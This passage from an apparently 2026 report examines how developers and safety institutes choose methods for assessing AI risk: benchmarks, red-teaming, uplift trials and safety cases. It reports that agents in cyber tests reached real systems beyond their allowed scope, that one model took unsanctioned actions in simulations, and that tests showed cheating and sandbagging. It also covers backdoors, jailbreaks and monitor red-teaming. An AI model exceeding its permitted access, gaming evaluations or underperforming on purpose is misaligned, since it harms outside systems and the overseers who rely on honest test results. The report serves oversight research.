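The index still needed interpreting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress over the year to October was about twice as fast as over the previous year. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the same policy alongside METR's report and thought that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

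Cotra also shows that it takes many assumptions to get from the index to what researchers experience. Progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through software alone might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and only labour increases, then labour has to grow by a factor of four to nine, the square of the algorithmic speedup. With the same scores, a different assumption about the importance of experiments would give a different factor.

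METR's investigation took months and drew on far more than benchmarks. It came about nine months after the release of Opus 4.6 and covered a year of research at Anthropic rather than a single product. This suggests that the company was willing to use a time-consuming method as the risk grew, although it did so late. Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

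METR, which has no AI model to sell, was also slow to replace its own test. Nine months passed between its uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 and its new results, long enough for horizons to grow almost sixfold at the current doubling time. METR did warn in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The work of making and timing long tasks could easily explain the delay, so a developer's slowness isn't proof of a commercial motive.

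Replacing long tasks will become even harder. If the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass the 32-hour tasks in the forum post's cost estimate less than a month after reaching 27 hours. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 270 hours would take 27,000 hours and cost over $8 million at the same hourly rate. The 50% horizon would reach those tasks too, a year after it reached 27 hours.

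METR and AISI, which don't release frontier models, both built harder tests. Developers more often turned to judgement or safeguards, which they could have ready for a release. This pattern supports the institutional explanation. But building tests is METR's and AISI's main work, so they might have chosen the same replacements regardless of the risk or deadline. OpenAI's use of expert red-teamers on Astra also counts against a simple rule.

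### The case for frequent, imperfect measurement

Even a good measurement goes out of date quickly when models improve this fast. Suppose a precise study takes six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the latest models will have horizons about three times as long as the study's figure by the time it appears. An immediate rough test would be more accurate, even if it were wrong by a factor of two. If horizons double every seven months, the study's figure would be too low by a factor of only 1.8, which is slightly better than the rough test.

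An assessor could correct the old figure by extending the trend, but would need frequent measurements to know the trend. A constant error in those measurements does little harm to the trend. If every human time in METR's data were twice the true value, every time horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. This is why ErnestScribbler could find a reliable trend even though the individual estimates were unreliable.

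The argument fails if the error changes over time. For example, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the available data. Models that become better at recognising tests would cause a similar problem. The argument doesn't work for a saturated test, because repeating the test shows only that models still pass.

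Developers can also use frequent benchmarks to decide when to pay for a more expensive assessment, as the escalation argument recommends. This works best when someone runs the benchmarks on every important model, but METR has limited staff and needs at least one to two weeks per model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

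## Red-teaming and human uplift trials

When a model scores near the top of a benchmark, assessors can still learn more by having skilled people attack it (red-teaming) or by measuring whether it helps people do something they otherwise couldn't (an uplift trial). Both methods take much more labour than running a benchmark, and the model may be out of date before an uplift trial finishes.

### Four kinds of red-teaming

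A developer that promises to red-team its models may mean any of four activities. The first is expert probing, in which specialists question a model about their own field to find out whether it has dangerous knowledge. A virologist, for example, might describe a failed experiment and judge whether the model's advice would fix it.

Testers who attack a model's safeguards assume that the model has dangerous knowledge and try to get past the protections around it. Ideally, they find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on almost any forbidden request. The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways to organise this work, including internal and outside teams, bounties for reporting flaws, and exercises that set an attacking team against a defending one. Testing each safeguard separately helps to locate a weak one, while testing them together can reveal failures that appear only in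 combination.

In an automated attack, software writes the prompts and refines them after each failure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer can rerun such an attack on every new version of a model. But the software needs a definition of success, so it won't find harms that the definition leaves out.

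Open-ended search does not define in advance what counts as a failure. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred an operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A test with a list of forbidden answers would probably have missed this. Open-ended search is also the hardest kind of red-teaming to fit into a release schedule, because nobody can say in advance when it will be finished.

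### When a red team finds nothing

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a successful demonstration proves that a model has an ability, although the ability may not carry over to other settings. Even a success needs checking, because a model that reached the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown that it can do the task. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

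A failure is harder to interpret. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures would be

(1 − *p*)^300.

The probability of this result falls to 5% when the success rate per attempt, *p*, is about 1%, so the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The calculation also overstates the safeguard's strength, because real attackers learn from their failures and may know tricks that the red team doesn't.

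The testers may have stopped too early. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that tests using little computing power can lead people to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI found that agents solved harder tasks when it raised the limit on how much computing power they could use.

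Sometimes a search misses some of the transcripts it should cover. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for incidents in which its models had reached real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, found in August in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. This result is much more reassuring than the first, partly because the wider search also found all four known incidents.

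Assessors can create the same kind of check deliberately by planting problems for a red team to find. AISI used an "auditing game" to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging. If a team finds 80% of planted flaws, and there was a 50% chance that a real one existed, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17%. Without a known detection rate, readers can't tell how much a clean report should reassure them.

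### How an uplift trial works

Red-teaming shows what skilled testers can get from a model, whereas an uplift trial shows whether the model helps the people described in the threat model. Active Site has run the largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory, and most forecasters failed to predict its results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's design.

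Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Random assignment made it unlikely that one group was much more able than the other. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models beforehand, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

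Researchers can't ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so the trial gave them five tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants worked alone. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one continuous project, as an attacker would have to.

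Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, completing all three core tasks. This prevents researchers from picking whichever measure looks best afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers did lower the standard for producing the virus after the sessions ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 90% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

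*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two groups. Active Site assumed rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. The formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 or so that the researchers calculated. But only 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling from that level, to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group.

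### What the Active Site trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

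Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

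The trial also suggests some reasons why models that beat experts on written tests helped so little in practice. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. More practised users could have got more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

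### The safeguards decision of May 2025

Anthropic had to decide on its safeguards before anyone had these results. By early 2025, as METR (2026) notes, AI models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks could no longer rule out danger. In May, a month before the Active Site trial started, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

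In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite "a well-resourced randomized controlled trial". He didn't name the trial, but he probably meant Active Site's, which tested Anthropic's models and received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs. However, he said the results were forthcoming, and Active Site's paper is dated six days before his post, so he may have meant another trial.

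Karnofsky concluded that he and others had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line", which they hoped developers would reach early enough to avoid imposing significant risk but late enough for the evidence to make global action realistic. In biology, Anthropic became unable to argue that its models were safe at least nine months, and perhaps much longer, before anyone could prove they were dangerous. If it had waited for proof, it would have released several models without the stronger safeguards. Adding them without proof looks like the right choice, since the evidence took so long to arrive. But Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether making the models so resistant to jailbreaks was worth the effort.

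The decision also limited how much the trial could affect Anthropic's safeguards. A large effect would have confirmed the need for safeguards that Anthropic already had, while the actual result was too imprecise to justify removing them. The trial is more useful for later decisions. METR points out that experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI, and that a future trial can now measure whether AI's contribution has grown.

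### Written plans and laboratory work

Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies are rare and that they had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time. In one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten novices tried to get bacteria to produce a human protein.

Trials without laboratory work are easier to run. Scale AI reports one in which novices did biology tasks on a computer, a setting the researchers chose to limit potential harm. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and later of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared PhD biologists who had access to the model with others who had only the internet. The biologists wrote plans but did not carry them out.

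| Trial | Participants | Task | With AI models, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6%; not significant |
| Los Alamos | 10 novices | One laboratory procedure | Some improvement; not significant |
| Scale AI | Novices | Biology tasks on a computer | About 4.2 times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9) |
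| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Biologists with PhDs | Written plan for reconstructing a virus | About twice the score |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with PhDs | Written plan for a catastrophic scenario | Score of 0.64, against 0.37; no plan fully workable |

The effects are large when participants produce text and small or undetectable when they work with their hands. A likely reason is that an AI model can write most of an answer but can't do the physical work. The trials differ in their models, participants and scoring, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the type of task. Still, a developer that relied only on written trials would probably overestimate the danger from novices.

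The written trials may be more accurate for experts, who already have the manual skills, so a better plan could be most of the help they need. This is untested, because the two hands-on trials included only novices.

### Trials and release dates

The Active Site sessions lasted eight weeks, but METR says the trial took a team of four more than a year. Developers typically have only a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of sessions. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The paper appeared six months after the last session, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

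Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can run trials well, especially on the operational side.

One proposal is to run a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check the benchmarks that developers run before each release. No single launch would have to wait for a trial. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so researchers could test several models in one trial without spending much more. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards after an alarming result, which they can't do for a model whose weights they have already published. For such a model, the trial would have to come before release, when schedule pressure is greatest.

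### Tests that reached real targets

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that AI agents had acted on real targets during cyber tests. Neither problem fit nor institutional convenience fully explains the changes that followed. A test may suit the question and have an organisation willing to pay for it, but still pose too much danger to outsiders to run.

OpenAI disclosed the first of these incidents on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to review its own records, and it stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from a partner's test environment, which had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about.

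AISI deliberately provided an internet connection because a capable human attacker would have one (*Incident Report*, 2026). Agents exceeded the scope of the test in ten of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but it kept the less restrictive arrangement in its cyber tests, where a capable agent could do particular damage. Realism was a good reason to choose that arrangement at first, but keeping it looks more like habit. AISI changed it only after an incident, as the institutional view would predict.

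AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that AISI could resume most evaluation activity after tightening its controls on internet access, introducing monitoring during tests, and reassessing their design. By 2 December, Kovacs (2026) was reporting AISI's results from Zero Energy in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, so the pause hadn't ended AISI's demanding cyber work.

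Anthropic restarted its cyber evaluations sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both internal evaluations and those by outside partners were running again by 31 August. Anthropic asked partners to test offline by default, check that each task could be solved, and state in the prompt what was out of bounds. If a test needed the internet, Anthropic and the partner would first work out whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of bounds.

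In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases involving real websites. Anthropic considered them much less severe than the summer's incidents but suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. KPRC AM 950's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company was improving its monitoring and planned to report on model behaviour more often. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described its own offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI had used its strongest models to search them for weaknesses before resuming frontier training.

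Offline tests lose some realism because an attacker can look up a newly published flaw or download a tool, while an offline agent has only what the testers supplied. This matters most when a model fails, since it may only have lacked a tool, whereas a success still demonstrates the ability. The loss is probably modest at Anthropic, which says most of its cyber test environments were never meant to be online. It is likely to be larger at AISI, where internet access used to be standard but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI hopes finer controls will preserve the realism its tests need.

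Simulation can replace some of what these tests have lost. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulated settings, where it couldn't affect anyone. But a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. Biologists have long made a similar compromise by testing novices on harmless stand-ins, and cyber testers now face it because the models they test have become capable enough to cause damage.

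### High stakes or a convenient schedule

Developers and their funders use costly methods for serious risks. The largest uplift trial concerned biological weapons, and OpenAI used expert red-teamers to assess Astra's hacking ability.

Within biology, however, the most expensive trial examined the easiest question to study. Karnofsky doesn't place chemical and biological weapons made by novices among the risks with the highest stakes. METR regards trials with expert teams as essential for studying unlikely but extremely damaging misuse, but says they would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, success is harder to define in original research, and the work needs closer oversight. Because of these difficulties, feasibility influenced the choice of subject at least as much as the size of the possible harm did.

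Release schedules affect the timing of tests. Red-teaming can take only days or weeks, so developers can do it before a launch. A nonprofit ran the Active Site trial outside any company's release process, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models while it was under way. Releasing a model before such a trial ends is defensible where strong safeguards are already in place, because the result is then less urgent. Developers can use red-teaming to check before a launch whether those safeguards work.

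The same defence doesn't apply to a danger that has no adequate safeguards yet. To have a trial's results in time, a developer would need to start work a year or more before it had a model that might be dangerous. METR similarly advises starting early on safeguards, which also take months to build. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons concerns models that could replace scarce experts, so a trial with expert teams is the obvious one to start early.

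## How government safety institutes choose

Government safety institutes test many of the same models as developers but have no products to launch. If commercial pressure shapes developers' methods, the institutes' methods for assessing the same risks should differ. The comparison is imperfect because institutes depend on ministers for their mandates and on developers for access to unreleased models.

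### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce the risks. The government founded it in November 2023, and by May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 researchers. In 2024, AISI said it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best available, because these gave the most insight into how AI was developing. It also argued that government testers have national security expertise that other testers lack.

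The American institute, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for national security risks, and compares American models with those of adversaries. It also helps industry develop voluntary standards and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre as "tiny" and reports that in November it had no permanent leader.

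| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Risks in its published work or mandate | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; loss of control; persuasion; fraud | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
| Main published methods | Benchmarks, simulated attacks, red-teaming, experiments with people | Capability tests, comparisons of American and Chinese models, guidance for other testers |

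AISI began with cheap tests, such as sets of automatically scored questions, which it describes as a common way to assess a model quickly. It later added more demanding tests, including longer scientific tasks and simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole sequence of attacks. In 2026 it released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which leaves more computing power for the results that are still uncertain. AISI has a limited budget too, and this tool saves money while losing little information.

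### What voluntary access allows

In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days. A delay that long could take up all the time AISI had to test a model before its release.

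Even without such interruptions, outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). These limits also restrict which methods an institute can use. With one week and an ordinary public interface, it can run its existing benchmarks and try some jailbreaks, but it can't run an uplift trial or examine the internals for signs that the model recognises tests. An institute may therefore use the same methods as a developer because both are working to the developer's release date.

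The US centre is closer to political power than AISI, which may help it get access but makes its independence less certain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In August, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell which methods the framework favours or why.

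### New names and new priorities

The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that the centre's current name follows the federal government's decision to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

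The American institute began writing about different models around the time "safety" was removed from its name. In late 2024, it and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Since June 2025, the model assessments in NIST's list of the renamed centre's publications have been of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and two versions of Z.ai's GLM. In March, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas, none of which mentions loss of control: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

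The growing risk from Chinese models could explain part of this change. Many of them have openly available weights, so their developers can't withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Open models are also convenient to test because testers don't need permission. The list covers only what the centre publishes, and the centre may also test American models under its voluntary agreements but keep the results confidential.

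The centre's approach to backdoors is harder to explain by the risk alone. A backdoor is a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. The centre's mandate mentions backdoors only in adversaries' systems. But in October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting harmful material in a model's training data may be easier than researchers had believed. An attacker could do this to an American model too. A foreign government's power over its own companies is a good reason to check their models first, but it doesn't justify leaving out other models.

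The UK's AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the new name reflected "a clearer, more focused remit". AISI published more on crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse material, but continued to study broader social effects, such as how chatbots inform voters, whether they flatter users and how much they help office workers. Its work on loss of control grew. In spring 2025 it introduced a benchmark for autonomous replication, and a year later it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

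The two governments therefore gave different priority to loss of control, although the same companies' models could pose the same danger in both countries. The institutes' choice of methods changed much less. Both still relied on capability tests, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. This suggests politicians had more influence over which risks and models the institutes studied than over how they studied them.

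A mandate can still influence methods indirectly. The US centre must concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which favours dangers that tests can already show. OpenAI's rule that it tracks only measurable risks has a similar effect. Scenario workshops and expert forecasts are most useful for dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, so the centre has less reason to use them.

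### AISI's October 2026 statement

On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. AISI was especially concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The institute called for new technical practices and controls, and offered to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

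The warning also applies to AISI's best-known work, testing finished models shortly before release. AISI had already begun to extend its methods as the risk changed. In July, it described early lessons from red-teaming the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving models. This work is harder because it requires more cooperation from companies than testing finished models does.

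AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI isn't a regulator. It therefore couldn't have imposed requirements. There is also a technical case against mandating them, since a rule that required today's practices might be obsolete within a year. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill and had only just regained access to their new models, so it would have had good reason to avoid talk of mandates whatever it thought of the technical case.

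According to the committee's report, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that developers will share models before release, disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment is less favorable than their own. Even the best method available to AISI may therefore have no effect on a developer's decision.

### A safety case for cyber ability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to train or use in a particular setting. In August 2024, AISI started a programme on AI safety cases, focused on loss of control in models more advanced than those of the time. Three months later, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provided a template for cyber risk. It sets out an inability argument, in which a developer tries to show that a model lacks the abilities needed to cause serious harm.

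The developer has to state its claims and work out what evidence would support them before choosing the tests. A simplified, hypothetical case might contain four claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The listed attacks cover all the ways the model could cause serious harm | Threat models, reviewed by outside experts | Attackers find a route that nobody listed |
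| A model that can't do the test tasks can't give much help with those attacks | Comparison of the tasks with real attacks | Attackers need help with something easier |
| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Good tools, enough computing power, checks for sandbagging | Attackers use the model more skilfully |
| The model clearly fails the tasks | Test results | The model passes with a few more attempts |

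Benchmark scores support only the last claim. A developer that wants to use its favourite benchmark would have to explain why a model that fails the benchmark couldn't help with the listed attacks. If the developer can't explain this, it needs a different test. The developer therefore starts with the attacks and chooses a test to fit them, whereas in the garbage can theory an organisation has a solution before it has a problem.

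Writing out the claims also shows how much uncertainty the argument contains. If a developer is 90% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it should be only about 66% sure that all four are true. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, it would need to be almost 99% sure of each claim. (The model could still be safe if a claim is false, so 66% is a measure of confidence in the argument and only a minimum for the model's safety.)

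Even with a template, a company could pick the tests it already has and then write claims to suit them. An outside reviewer would be more likely to notice, though, because the weak link between the tests and the claims would be written down.

Inability arguments also fail once a model has the ability in question. After OpenAI's latest models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network, it would be very difficult to argue that they couldn't help with serious attacks. OpenAI would need to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, and AISI published an example of such a safety case in May 2025. Developers have since taken an interest in safety cases. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed using them during training.

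### Why institutes and developers use similar methods

AISI and the leading developers assess cyber and biological misuse in largely the same way. They use benchmarks, tasks for AI agents and red-teaming, although AISI has no commercial reason to prefer these methods. We would expect this similarity if organisations chose their methods based on the risk.

They could also agree because they share people and tools. In its first months, AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026, AISI published a guide to its technical systems that other organisations could use for "building their own AISI". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that a company, Scale AI, also developed a benchmark to help government agencies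 judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, a measure much like METR's time horizon.

Government institutes also coordinate their testing internationally. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a network of government bodies from ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The network has published a list of key practices for evaluating AI capabilities. In July 2025, AISI also reported on an international exercise to improve the testing of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Institutes that work together on testing will tend to use similar methods. Their agreement on how to run an automated test is useful, but it is little help in judging whether an automated test was the right choice.

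NIST wrote guidance for benchmarks, the cheaper method, before guidance for uplift trials. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the corresponding draft on measuring uplift, which came out on 24 November, with comments open until February 2027. Guidance on benchmarks probably helps more people, since far more organisations run them, but a design mistake in an uplift trial wastes more money.

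Persuasion is a better case for separating the explanations, because AISI and OpenAI use different methods for it. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release, whereas AISI ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. This difference supports the institutional view, because OpenAI can monitor how people use its products, while AISI can't see users' conversations but can recruit volunteers and has no product launch to delay. AISI's experiments also weaken OpenAI's reason for not testing before release, although an experiment on persuasion may not predict how well a real influence campaign would work.

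None of the work listed on AISI's blog between February 2024 and October 2026 is presented as an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. AISI has no investors to alarm, which suggests that the absence of such estimates isn't due to commercial motives. Nor does AISI object to using expert judgement, since it has interviewed experts about what prevents AI from automating most intellectual work and funded Epoch AI to interview researchers about automating AI research. The reason may be that it hired people who are good at testing models. Officials may also make estimates that they don't publish, or prefer to avoid a number that would oblige ministers to act.

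The British government hasn't given AISI a limit to compare such a number with, either. The committee's list of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements begins with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Developers' frameworks have the same gap. Commercial interest may contribute to it, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AISI is a public body with no product and has the gap too.

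### Proposals for deeper access

Institutes could choose from more methods if they had access to more information about developers and their models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Depending on the audit, this could include a model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. The auditors would assess the whole company as well as its models, since a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it.

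The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At the next level, auditors would rely less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

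Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the company's. This would make it easier to tell why assessors use a method, because the person choosing it would have no stake in the product's launch. Auditors who depend on repeat business could still learn to please their clients, so the proposal includes rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and expire when they no longer held. For example, an audit based on a particular set of safeguards would expire when the company replaced them.

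In an embedded assessment, outside assessors would work inside a company while it develops a model. They could then observe training and internal use, where AISI now sees risks emerging. METR's investigation of research at Anthropic came fairly close to this, but Anthropic's redactions show that the public doesn't necessarily learn more when assessors get deeper access.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, because a company's own staff know its systems best. It also points out that few organisations can do this work securely and well, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and may be impossible if the company can't share its techniques or infrastructure.

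The shortage of assessors is a serious obstacle, and new auditing rules could worsen it by requiring more audits than qualified people can do. Confidentiality is easier to handle. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers in similar ways.

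Neither obstacle is a reason for developers to decide the timing and depth of an outside assessment, as they do now. The Forum says they choose whatever is likely to produce meaningful results, but they can also choose the option least likely to delay a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further, saying that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors they select. That overlooks the work of the safety institutes, though they also need a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

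The Forum thinks outside assessors may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. Governments have both, but the US centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. For classified work, it has to coordinate with defence and intelligence agencies, whose methods the public is even less likely to see.

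## Whether laws and industry standards change the choice

New legal duties change developers' incentives without changing the risk, so they can be used to test whether incentives affect which methods developers choose. Developers now have these duties in the European Union and California, and soon will in New York and Illinois. Legal requirements are among the ten factors in the IEC standard, so changing methods to comply isn't a sign of bad judgement. But if developers adopt a feasible method only once a law requires it, the reason they didn't use it earlier was probably institutional.

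### What the European code requires

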